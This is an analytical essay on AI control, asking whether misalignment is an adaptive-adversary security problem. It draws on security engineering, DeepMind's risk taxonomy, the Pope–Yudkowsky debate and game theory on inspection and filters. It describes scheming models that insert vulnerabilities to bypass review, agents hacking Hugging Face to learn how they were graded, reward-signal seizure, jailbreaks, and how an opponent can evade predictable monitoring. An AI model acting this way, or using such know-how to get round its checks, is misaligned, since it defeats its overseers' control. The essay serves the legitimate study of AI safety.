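# AI control's worst-case assumption and whether misalignment is a security problem

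## Attackers, accidents and the idea of AI control

AI control is a branch of AI safety that tries to limit the harm an AI model could do if it were working against its developers. Most safety research aims to give models the right goals. Control researchers plan for the possibility that this effort has failed, and study what would still prevent the model from doing serious damage. Developers now apply control to agents, AI systems that write and run code or carry out other long tasks with little supervision.

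AI control takes its methods largely from computer security, which has fed a dispute over whether misalignment is a security problem. Misalignment here means an AI system knowingly acting against what its developer intended. If a company has to guard against its own model much as it guards against hackers, misalignment starts to look like a security problem, and people who work in security plan for the worst. But some, including the AI researcher Quintin Pope, hold that only the humans who misuse a model behave like attackers.

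The dispute gained some urgency in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers largely saw this as a failure of alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners largely blamed companies for skipping basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan use "AI control" and "security for AI agents" interchangeably. They agree with the practitioners that the incident was primarily a security problem, but doubt that thirty-year-old security methods will be enough.

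### Safety engineering and security engineering

Safety engineering designs systems to withstand faults and accidents, such as a lightning strike or a mistyped dose, while security engineering designs them to withstand deliberate attacks. The best-known image of the difference comes from *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which describes a network controlled by an opponent as perhaps the most obstructive computer anyone could build. Its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", whereas ordinary programmers work with Murphy's computer, which goes wrong at random. Bruce Schneier later drew a similar contrast in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), writing that a reliable program has to survive random errors, but a secure one has to survive an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail in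 the worst way at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that computers use to establish whom they are dealing with. In one of their examples, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight while its mainframes were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine compared it with the PIN the customer typed. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with access to a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the fraud led to at least two criminal trials before the bank moved to fully online checking.

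This would hardly ever happen by accident. The data on the strip would have to become corrupted into another customer's valid account number while leaving the PIN intact, and the person holding the card would have to be willing to take the money. A safety engineer could reasonably leave it off the list of hazards.

Suppose harm requires three independent faults on the same day, each with a one-in-a-thousand daily chance. By accident they coincide about once in a billion days, but an opponent who can cause each fault can cause all three on the same day. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, makes the more general claim that it is much harder to keep a system out of strange states when something selects for those states than when they arise by chance, because the selecting force can search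 regions the designer never imagined. As worded, the claim applies whether that force is a thief or a process with no mind.

Security engineers are also pessimistic because flaws can stay hidden for years. In 1978 Needham co-authored a scheme for two parties to confirm each other's identity in three messages. Seventeen years passed before another researcher noticed that a third party could relay the messages and pass for one of the two. (The mathematician John Conway had described an equivalent trick in postal chess, in which someone plays white against one grandmaster and black against another, and forwards each one's moves to the other.) A flaw in a 1982 scheme by Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco went unnoticed for twelve years. Both schemes were only a few lines long, and experts could examine them the whole time. So a review that finds no flaws is weaker evidence of security when an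 opponent can keep looking. The opponent also has the easier job, because an attacker needs only one weakness while the defender must close them all, which security engineers call the attacker-defender asymmetry.

Real attackers are often less cunning than the image of a devil suggests. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting mistakes in design and management. For example, the makers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of money encoded in the customer's token but forgot to protect the tariff, so tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour kept a meter running almost forever.

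The habit of mind that catches such things is called the security mindset. Schneier (2008) writes in *The Security Mindset* that ordinary engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. In another of his examples, a student collected her car after a service by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could have collected it.

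Commenters on the essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of the commenters, Pat Cahalan, suggested what seems the right correction. Engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood under the foundations, while security professionals study failures that someone causes deliberately. Cahalan added that in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to, since natural mishaps can be orders of magnitude more likely than malice. Treating everything as an attack can therefore draw effort away from the failures that actually occur.

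### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

The distinction carries over to AI in a scheme from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the ways in which advanced AI could do harm into four areas and name a key driver for each. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.)

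| Risk area | What happens | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | The AI gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny and that it knows to be wrong |
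| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | AI companions and entertainment draw people away from real relationships |

Misalignment and misuse can overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company.

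Shah and colleagues are fairly relaxed about mistakes. "When there is no adversary", they write, standard safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Developers can keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions would be disastrous, check actions before they take effect, and extend a system's use in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do. They think these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that "severe harm" sets a very high bar. They also expect defences built to withstand an adversary to be good enough against mistakes. Defences built against mistakes will not necessarily stop an adversary, as the British bank found. The rest of the paper sets aside mistakes and structural risks and covers misuse and misalignment, the two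 areas where an adversary drives the risk.

The scheme puts the model in the same position as the hacker, but it uses the word "adversary" in a wide sense because Shah and colleagues have an expansive notion of what an AI system "knows". They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it produces harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. They define an intrinsic reason as any factor that the system could in principle predict, whether or not it could put that factor into words. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it.

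A lending model that marks down applicants from minority groups meets this test, and so does a chatbot that praises an argument because the user has said they like it. To a security engineer, an adversary is an agent that looks for weak points in a defence in order to bring about what the defender wants to prevent. Neither system does this. Both do harm in a regular way that an auditor can measure, and neither changes its behaviour because it is being audited.

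Another of the paper's scenarios does fit the stricter sense. Developers train a system to write code and reward it for each change that goes into use. It learns to care about getting changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, with more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. Shah and colleagues say that the system is now in an adversarial relationship with its overseers. They call the general pattern deceptive alignment and say it is the risk that worries them most. A closely related and more common term is scheming, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well for strategic reasons until it can act on them.

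The second row of the table therefore puts everything from statistical bias to scheming under one label. This is reasonable because Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences that suit them, and defences against a bad AI differ a good deal from defences against a bad user. An engineer can use the label to choose among defences, but not to determine whether a particular misaligned model searches and adapts as a human attacker does.

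Other classifications put the same danger in different categories. Analysts used to work mostly with two, intentional misuse and accidental failure. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised this division in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) for leaving out effects such as AI's influence on nuclear deterrence. Under it, a model that turned on its developer would presumably have counted as an accident, since no human meant it to happen. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 still groups possible loss of control with unreliability, under "malfunctions", according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. DeepMind has used two names for the neighbouring category, "mistakes" in its paper and "accidents" in the blog post that announced it, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and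 colleagues, 2025).

The post's example of misalignment also shows how hard it can be to separate attackers from accidents. A user asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. The system is certainly an attacker from the cinema's point of view, but it is less clearly one from the developer's, because it may only have been pursuing the user's request too literally.

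### What control assumes

AI control uses safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues model these safeguards on how a company protects itself against an insider it doesn't trust. The worst-case assumption is that the model is hostile and capable, and developers plan for this whether or not they believe it. To test the safeguards, a red team (people or systems assigned to play the attacker) prompts or retrains a model to attempt a safe stand-in for real harm, and evaluators observe how far it gets.

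In its June 2026 public account of its own programme, DeepMind makes the worst-case assumption without accusing its agents of being misaligned. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare control to a driving instructor's second set of pedals. The instructor trusts the student but stays ready to brake. The assumption covers an agent that actively tries to evade oversight or smuggle a model out of the company, but Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it as made "for security-planning purposes".

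The company reports seeing milder behaviour. After analysing a million coding tasks carried out by agents, Shah and Flynn write that most of the events their monitoring flagged did not stem from adversarial intent. Agents had often misread an instruction or pursued the user's goal too eagerly. The finding is limited, since a model that hid its conduct well would not appear among the flagged events. Still, Shah and Flynn can plan for a hostile agent and report mostly clumsy ones without contradiction.

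### The argument to be tested

The case for treating misalignment as a security problem, so far as it rests on the practice of control, runs as follows.

1. AI control plans as if the model were an adaptive attacker, one that chooses its next move in light of the defence and of what has happened so far.
2. Planning of this kind is security reasoning.
3. So misalignment is an adaptive-adversary problem.
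4. So it is false that only misuse deserves security's pessimism.

The first step fairly describes what control researchers do, at least when they plan for the worst case. The second is nearly true by definition, given what Schneier means by the security mindset. If the third is true, the fourth is hard to reject, because a clean test record gives little assurance against an opponent who searches for weaknesses and adapts.

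The doubtful step is the one from 2 to 3. Steps 1 and 2 describe how engineers plan, and step 3 describes what they are planning against. Anderson and Needham give an example where the two don't match. At the end of their paper, they recommend imagining that the computer is "thoroughly wicked" even when building a system to tolerate ordinary faults, because the exercise may lead to sturdier designs. An engineer who takes this advice is doing security reasoning in the full sense, even though the computer has only ordinary faults.

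This leaves step 3 unsupported but not refuted. Misaligned models may still be adaptive adversaries, but evidence for that would have to come from how models behave and what training does to them.

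## The claim that only human misusers act like attackers

Whether misaligned models are adaptive adversaries depends partly on whether the models themselves adapt or only the humans misusing them do. Quintin Pope (2023) took up this question in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a claim-by-claim response to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote its dialogue on the security mindset, had argued there that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5% and thought Yudkowsky relied too much on intuitions from computer security.

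### The 99% argument

Pope compares a security measure and an alignment technique that each work 99% of the time. The security measure blocks 99% of new attacks at first but soon blocks almost none, because attackers find out what gets through and switch to it. The alignment technique keeps producing a model with acceptable values in 99% of attempts. Pope writes, "There's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise". The technique works through gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to improve its score in training. Gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others, but these tendencies don't shift because a developer has found a good way to use them.

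If each new attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker needs about a hundred tries on average, and can then repeat the successful attack or sell it. Nearly every attack will then succeed until the defender fixes the vulnerability. But a developer who trains a hundred models with a technique that works 99% of the time should expect about one bad model, and the next model is no more likely to be bad than the first.

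MIRI's dialogue has a starker version of the contrast. A system that takes one kilobyte of input has roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of these make it misbehave. If inputs arrive without regard to the flaw, even at a billion a second, the system won't meet a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the system can aim for one. So much depends on whether anything steers towards the flaws. Pope thinks attackers do and gradient descent doesn't.

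A 1% failure rate could still be far too high if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, because the chance that at least one of those hundred models goes wrong is about 63%. Pope thinks there are fairly simple ways to raise reliability from 99% to nearly 100%, such as training several models and having them check each other, or searching for inputs on which they disagree. If failures were independent, three models would all go wrong only once in a million times. But Pope also argues in the same post that similar training on similar data produces similar minds, and models that similar could easily share a flaw.

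Pope's 99% refers to attempts to train a model. A single model that behaves well in 99% of situations is less safe than that figure suggests, because someone can look for the other 1%. Pope accepts that users do this. ChatGPT's training kept the vast majority of ordinary conversations within OpenAI's rules, but it quickly failed against a clever prompter. Pope argues that "the adversarial optimization is coming from the users, not from the model". ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards situations where it could break the rules.

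*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), a position paper, describes users similarly. It describes safety fine-tuning, the extra training that gives a model its guardrails, as a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch each attack and leave many similar ones open. But the paper applies the same criticism to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted) and to loss of control. Pope would presumably object to that extension, since those cases may involve no outsider probing the defences.

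Pope's more general reason for distrusting the comparison with security is that neural networks tolerate crude changes. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, or improve it by doubling its size. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense, and at worst opens a serious hole. This is a real difference, but it mostly shows that networks cope well with what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance. It is much weaker evidence that networks can withstand changes chosen to do damage, like those made by the clever prompters who got past ChatGPT's training.

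Pope argues that nobody should demand perfect robustness. Torture or starvation could probably make any human act badly, but we don't conclude that all humans have bad values. Pope would instead judge a person or an AI system by whether they move towards such situations or away from them. As an early test, Pope described to GPT-4 an imaginary hospital where adversarial inputs threatened to corrupt its evaluation of medicines. In about 20% of runs, GPT-4 said it could not control the cameras it saw through. In the other runs, it turned the cameras off about half the time and almost always said it would alert the staff.

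A model's account of what it would do in a story is only weak evidence, because it may not match what the model does on real tasks. A better objection, from one reader, is that ChatGPT had nothing to gain from escaping its rules. An agent with a long-running goal might gain from escaping its rules whenever they block an effective way to reach that goal.

### Jailbreaks and two meanings of control

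Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They denied that jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, show AI to be hard to control. They wrote that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". In their view, the developer controls the model by training it, the user controls it by prompting it, and the model tends to obey whoever acted last. Pope had already compared this to ping-pong, where someone who decided that the ball had an intrinsic tendency to reverse direction would be overlooking the players.

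Belrose and Pope use "control" to mean getting an AI system to do what one wants, which differs from its meaning in "AI control". A jailbreak is control by their definition, but a control researcher would call it a safeguard failure.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, objected to the remark in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever anyone typed, but a little adversarial pressure made it say them. Marks concluded that the developer had failed at alignment, even if the attacker had succeeded. On his account, part of the problem is that the model still has drives from its early training on web text, such as a drive to continue a passage plausibly, and removing unwanted drives is part of aligning it.

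A commenter, Noosphere89, defended Belrose and Pope by arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak: "The AI is not jailbreaking itself, here." I think this answers a different complaint from the one Marks made. Marks is right that jailbreaks reveal gaps in what training achieved, but they don't show a model looking for those gaps, and only this second point, which is Noosphere89's, bears on whether the model is an adversary. Mikhail Samin, in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), wrote that people worried about extinction don't use the argument from jailbreaks.

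Byrnes worried instead that the essay applies only to AI trained much as today's language models are. Belrose and Pope had argued that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry involved to improve the AI's performance in training. Byrnes replied that a human can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, and that future AI may learn more as brains do, continuously and on the job. Such a system would differ from the version its developers had tested as soon as it learned something new. Belrose answered that developers could include such learning in their tests, and that the argument depends only on having direct access to the network's internals.

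The dispute matters for the 99% argument, which applies most clearly when training ends before the model starts work. If a system keeps learning, its actions help determine its training data. Pope accepts that this can create self-reinforcing loops, but expects them to be easier to oversee because the data is visible.

Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, indefinitely. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the founders of AI control research, thought this would work if each generation could properly align its successor. He thought it might fail if developers could only get useful work out of the successor while preventing catastrophes, because the AI could act against them once its tasks became too hard for humans to check. Success at the easy kind of control would then give no assurance that control would hold against an unwilling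 model.

### Whether training "thinks back"

Pope accepts that a sufficiently catastrophic failure of alignment would create an adversarial intelligence, the misaligned AI itself. But he denies that this possibility makes present work on training adversarial: "The misaligned AI does not reach out from the space of possible failures". Similarly, a child could grow up to be a burglar, but raising the child is not a contest with a burglar. Pope jokes about a parenting book based on the security mindset.

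Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, challenged this claim in the comments on *My Objections*. Gray said the difference between ordinary software engineering and computer security is "whether the system is thinking back". He argued that Pope had treated malicious users as the only intelligence involved, when the point of AI is that the system is intelligent too, so the threat can come from the system itself. Gray also asked how Pope explained specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose.

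Pope replied that a misaligned AI, once created, would reason against its developers, unlike the laws governing training, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. Pope considered specification gaming the real research problem, but said that it involved no opponent and that researchers had made enormous progress on it. Models pretrained on large amounts of text are better at inferring what a limited set of examples is meant to teach. One study found that with more pretraining, a language model relied less on shortcuts and memorised answers and more on the proper linguistic rule.

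Gray agreed that training is neutral, in that it isn't trying to trick anyone. It searches through possible programs for one that scores well on the chosen data and scoring rule. But he thought the choice of data and scoring rule largely determines whether the resulting program is an adversary. He believed most choices would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset to pick a good one. He suspected this was his real disagreement with Pope.

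Some researchers also expect an adversary to appear during training. They worry that gradient descent will produce a system with its own aims, which then manipulates the rest of its training to protect them. This would undermine the 99% argument, because something inside the training process would then be responding to the developer. Pope thinks this is unlikely, partly because such a system would have few ways to influence its own training. Marks, though a critic, agrees that gradient descent probably makes it harder for a model to retain thinking that doesn't help it score well.

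### What follows from Pope's argument

The view that only human misusers act like attackers combines three statements:

1. Training is not an adversary.
2. The chatbots of early 2023 did not attack their own safeguards.
3. So security reasoning belongs only to misuse.

Gray and Pope agree that training is not an adversary, and it is hard to see how gradient descent could be one. Gradient descent can still make a check less effective without being an adversary, but that is a separate problem. Pope's description of ChatGPT also seems fair for its time. Users worked hard to get it to misbehave, and there was little sign that it worked towards misbehaving when they left it alone.

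The conclusion that only human misusers act like attackers doesn't follow, because a neutral process can produce things that aren't neutral. Evolution has no intentions, but it produced humans, some of whom are burglars. Pope has good reasons to doubt that evolution tells us much about what AI training will produce, but the inference fails if training could produce an AI that acts like an attacker. A commenter on the exchange with Gray distinguished Pope's claim about the laws of training from a claim about the minds they create.

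ChatGPT's behaviour can't settle the matter for every later system either. It answered one message at a time and had few tools, so it had little opportunity to attack anything. Researchers have to observe today's agents to establish how they behave. Even if no model ever turned out to be an adversary, security reasoning might still be useful, as in Anderson and Needham's exercise of imagining a wicked computer.

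Pope's claim is narrower than the conclusion that only human misusers act like attackers. He says the part of alignment research that tries to give AI good values is unlike security because nobody is trying to defeat it. In the same passage, he says other parts of alignment research do face adversaries, and he counts a misaligned AI as one. A developer could therefore accept everything Pope says about training and still practise AI control.

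### Yudkowsky's rule about superhuman adversaries

Yudkowsky treats AI less as an enemy than Pope's criticism might suggest. In *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a site he used to explain alignment, he acknowledges that AI safety needs a different mindset from computer security, "since if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary". He calls this a large "if", and wants designers to borrow habits from computer security to make everything go right.

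His argument is based on what a designer has to show. A bridge-builder needs to find one design d that stands up, written ∃d S(d), while a security engineer needs a design d against which every attack a within the opponents' reach fails, written ∃d ∀a F(a, d). The security requirement is harder to meet, and it is also harder to know whether one has met it.

Yudkowsky thinks that a designer still relies on a claim about every case when an AI optimises for something, even if nobody is attacking. Suppose the designer gives the AI a measure of success U and expects it to choose the outcome x*. The designer is implicitly claiming that U(x) ≤ U(x*) for every outcome x that the AI could bring about. A single overlooked outcome with a higher score makes the claim false, and a powerful optimiser is likely to find it.

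The article's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get even more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI pursues only reward, so this would not be a malfunction. In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress what it senses would do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that it could get far more reward by arranging for a stream of encrypted zeros and then revealing the key.

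These examples are convincing about agents that maximise a score by definition. Pope doubts that trained networks will be agents of this kind. He thinks rewards shape how a network thinks without necessarily making it want reward, much as water settles at the lowest point without looking for ways to dig the lakebed deeper. If he is right, the gap between U and what the designer wants is still a problem, but the system may not search for it. Neither AIXI nor water is much of a guide to a real AI agent, so the examples clarify the disagreement more than they resolve it.

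The article's final rule for the mindset is never to face a superhuman adversary at all, which has no close counterpart in computer security. Yudkowsky distinguishes between security that keeps out a little brother, security that keeps out a major government, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He thinks the last is unobtainable, and that people could hardly know if they had it. He writes that "the winning move is not to play," and that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone.

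To apply the rule, designers should ask whether their AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, they should treat this as a bug, just as NASA would want to fix a probe that crashed whenever the other seven planets lined up. Yudkowsky allows that a concrete bunker laced with explosives may be a sensible precaution in case the AI turns out badly, but he objects to making it the main plan. On this view, AI control could be a reasonable backup against models that are not yet superhuman, but it would be unwise to depend on it after that.

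### Where an adversary would come from

Ben Pace and Rohin Shah had debated much of this in 2019. In an essay on why a useful system need not be secure, Pace argued that as developers make a system vastly superintelligent, their main concern has to be security from adversarial forces. He thought that optimists such as Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, were tacitly assuming that no powerful pressure would exploit the differences between an AI's objective and human values.

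Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper on the four areas of risk, agreed that security is necessary once a powerful adversary exists, but he thought developers could avoid building one. They could make systems that try to do what people want or, if this proved impossible, limit the systems' power or not build them. He thought developers should assume a hostile and far more powerful AI, and then work out how to secure it, only as a last resort.

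Shah still saw a place for something like security thinking. When developers use a detector to catch early signs of hostility, nobody is attacking the detector yet. But a system it misses may become an adversary, and the mistake may then be very hard to correct. Shah concluded that developers need very low rates of failure "in the absence of adversarial optimization". I think this is the most useful formulation in the debate, because it explains how Pope can be right about training while 99% is still far from good enough.

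Someone replying to Shah pointed out that MIRI's researchers also want to avoid creating an adversary, and think this is most of the difficulty. They worry about powerful searches that find strange, extreme solutions with loopholes, and think that handling such searches badly would likely produce a hostile AI. Shah found the clarification helpful but remained more hopeful. He expected AI to fail in visible and survivable ways first, which would show developers what they had overlooked. He also expected useful systems to absorb common sense and some human caution, so they would tend to avoid extreme solutions. All this assumed gradual progress, and Shah said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in capability.

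Another explanation of the pressure starts with the developer's assumptions, such as that the training data contains nothing harmful or that tests will catch whatever slips through. Danger arises only if some such assumption is false. But an AI system is meant to find out what is true, so a more capable system is more likely to discover the false assumption. If the developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data, for example, a clever enough system may be able to infer it from the gap left behind. The developer would then prefer a less capable system, which, according to this argument, is what it means to be in an adversarial situation.

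The argument gives a good reason to expect hidden mistakes to matter more as AI improves, but it doesn't show that there is an adversary. A night guard who notices that the vault is unlocked has discovered a false assumption, but whether the bank loses money depends on what the guard wants. Likewise, an AI system that finds a hole in its safeguards will exploit it only if doing so serves some aim of its own or its user's.

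### Where the two sides differ

Pope and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating a hostile AI. Pope thinks research should aim for methods that don't produce one, and says Yudkowsky wants this too but "just thinks it's much harder". Neither proposes to rely on outwitting a superintelligence. They disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce an adversary by mistake. The comparison with computer security can't settle this, because it concerns what to do about an adversary that already exists.

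Yudkowsky considers catastrophe nearly certain, while Pope put it at around 5% in March 2023 and, with Belrose, at about 1% later that year. Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. Belrose said that the 1% leaves out failures that resemble misuse. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, expects that even if there were an easy way to keep AI under control, somebody would build a power-seeking AI to get rich, win a war or just see what happened. That person would have deliberately made the AI an adversary to everyone else.

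## What makes an opponent adaptive

Pope, Yudkowsky and their commenters disagreed about whether training would produce an adversary, but said little about what an adversary must be able to do. Computer scientists have had to define adversaries more precisely, because a defence that works against one kind can fail completely against another. They define an adversary by what it can respond to, not by how clever or hostile it is.

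### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An online algorithm has to make decisions one at a time without knowing what comes next. A standard example manages a cache, a small, fast memory that holds a fixed number of pages of data. When the cache is full and a program requests a page that isn't in it, the computer has to fetch that page and remove another, without knowing which pages the program will request later. Researchers judge such an algorithm by its competitive ratio. For a cache, this is roughly the number of fetches the algorithm makes divided by the fewest it could have made knowing the whole sequence of requests in advance. A guaranteed ratio has to hold for every sequence, so researchers imagine an adversary who chooses the requests.

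*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) classifies these adversaries by what they see. An oblivious adversary knows how the algorithm works but has to write out the whole sequence of requests before the algorithm starts. An adaptive adversary makes each request after seeing how the algorithm answered the earlier ones. Albers, in *Online algorithms*, considers it crucial whether the adversary is allowed to see the outcomes of the algorithm's random choices.

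If the algorithm makes no random choices, an adversary who knows it can predict every answer, so watching the answers gives no further advantage. Randomness can help against an oblivious adversary, who can't watch. For a cache with room for 100 pages, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than 100, but a randomised algorithm facing an oblivious adversary can guarantee 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomness gives no advantage against their strongest adaptive adversary, who watches every answer and can put off its own decisions until the sequence is complete.

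Cryptographers make a similar distinction between static and adaptive corruption. They study groups of parties who compute something together, such as the result of a vote, without revealing their inputs, while an adversary takes over ("corrupts") some of them. A static adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the computation starts, while an adaptive one chooses during the computation, using what it has learned so far. *Static vs. Adaptive Security in Perfect MPC* (Asharov, Cohen and Shochat, 2022) calls the adaptive setting more realistic.

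*Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which an adaptive adversary succeeds where a static one almost always fails. A dealer splits a secret among a small, randomly chosen group, so that only the whole group can reconstruct it, and then publishes the group's names. Suppose there are 100 parties, the group has five members, and the adversary can take over 25 parties. A static adversary has to choose its 25 before the names are published, so it captures the whole group only about once in 1,400 times. An adaptive adversary can wait for the list, take over those five parties and reconstruct the secret.

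An adversary doesn't always gain from being adaptive. Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues found in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* that when there are few parties and the adversary only listens, security against a static adversary is roughly equivalent to security against an adaptive one. If the adversary can also change messages, the two can differ with only three parties. In their example, a sender passes one bit to two recipients, one after the other. The adaptive adversary takes over the first recipient, reads the bit, and then decides whether to take over the sender and change the bit that goes to the second. Adapting helps here because the adversary learns the bit while it can still change the second message.

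Machine-learning researchers use the same words a little differently. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an oblivious attacker is unaware of the defence, whereas the oblivious adversary of online algorithms knows it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of it. So someone who studies a filter and sends a single message written to get past it, without waiting for any response, is adaptive in the machine-learning sense and oblivious in Ben-David's. An opponent can have either advantage, knowing the defence or learning from its own attempts, without the other.

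### Who moves second

Suppose harm could occur in any of 100 places and an inspector has time to check ten. The inspector will catch a fault that occurs at random 10% of the time. An opponent who knows which ten places the inspector checks will use one of the other ninety, and the inspector will never catch it. The inspector does the same work in both cases, but the opponent can respond to the inspector's choice.

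If the opponent has to choose first and the inspector then draws ten places at random, the catch rate goes back to 10%, however clever the opponent is. With a fresh draw each time, the chance of escaping seven times in a row is 0.9^7, or about 48%. An opponent who needs seven successes, and whom a single catch would stop, therefore has about a 52% chance of failing.

The inspector can get this benefit without moving second, by choosing what to check at random. The opponent can know that the inspector checks ten random places every day, as long as it can't find out which ten. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used this idea to schedule vehicle checkpoints and patrols with sniffer dogs. *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* (Jain, Pita and colleagues) describes the software behind the schedules. The software assumes that an attacker will study the police's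 plan and choose the best response to it.

Committing openly to a plan can even help the defender. In a small game that Jain and colleagues use as an illustration, the defender gets a payoff of 2 if both sides choose at the same time. If the defender first commits to tossing a coin between two moves, the average payoff rises to 3.5, because the other player's best response then suits the defender better. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011) that some attackers can't observe the plan, for example when the guards are undercover, or don't bother to. They show that in a large class of security games, the defender's best plan against an attacker who observes it is also a best response to one who doesn't. This result can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once.

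Keeping a fixed choice secret is weaker than making a fresh random choice every day. Suppose the inspector secretly picks ten of 100 places and checks the same ten every day. An opponent who tries seven different places has about a 53% chance of getting caught at least once. But an opponent who gets through at one place can keep going back there, so the total risk over seven attempts is only the 10% risk of the first.

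Opponents can also gain by choosing when to act. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. In the simplest case, the inspector can visit on one of two days, and the other side can break a rule on either day. The other side gains 1 if it gets away with the violation and loses 1 if it is caught.

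If the inspector tosses a coin to choose which of the two days to visit, an opponent who decides in advance which day to break the rule will break even on average. An opponent who can watch the inspector does better by obeying the rule on the first day. If the inspector comes that day, the opponent can safely break the rule on the second. If not, the inspector must be coming on the second day, so it is best to obey then too. This opponent is never caught and gains 1/2 on average. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability only 1/3, which reduces the opponent's average gain to 1/3, though no schedule can reduce it to zero.

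### Two filters

Suppose a developer puts two filters in a row and each stops 99% of the faults that reach it. If the filters fail independently, one fault in 10,000 gets past both.

Independence is a strong assumption even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that engineers' claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. They use a standard formula from reliability engineering:

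chance that both miss = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the filters tend to miss the same things. Suppose 2% of faults are hard to spot, each filter misses a random half of those, and neither misses anything else. Each filter still stops 99% of faults. But a quarter of the hard faults get past both filters, which is one in 200 of all faults, compared with one in 10,000 if the filters' misses were independent.

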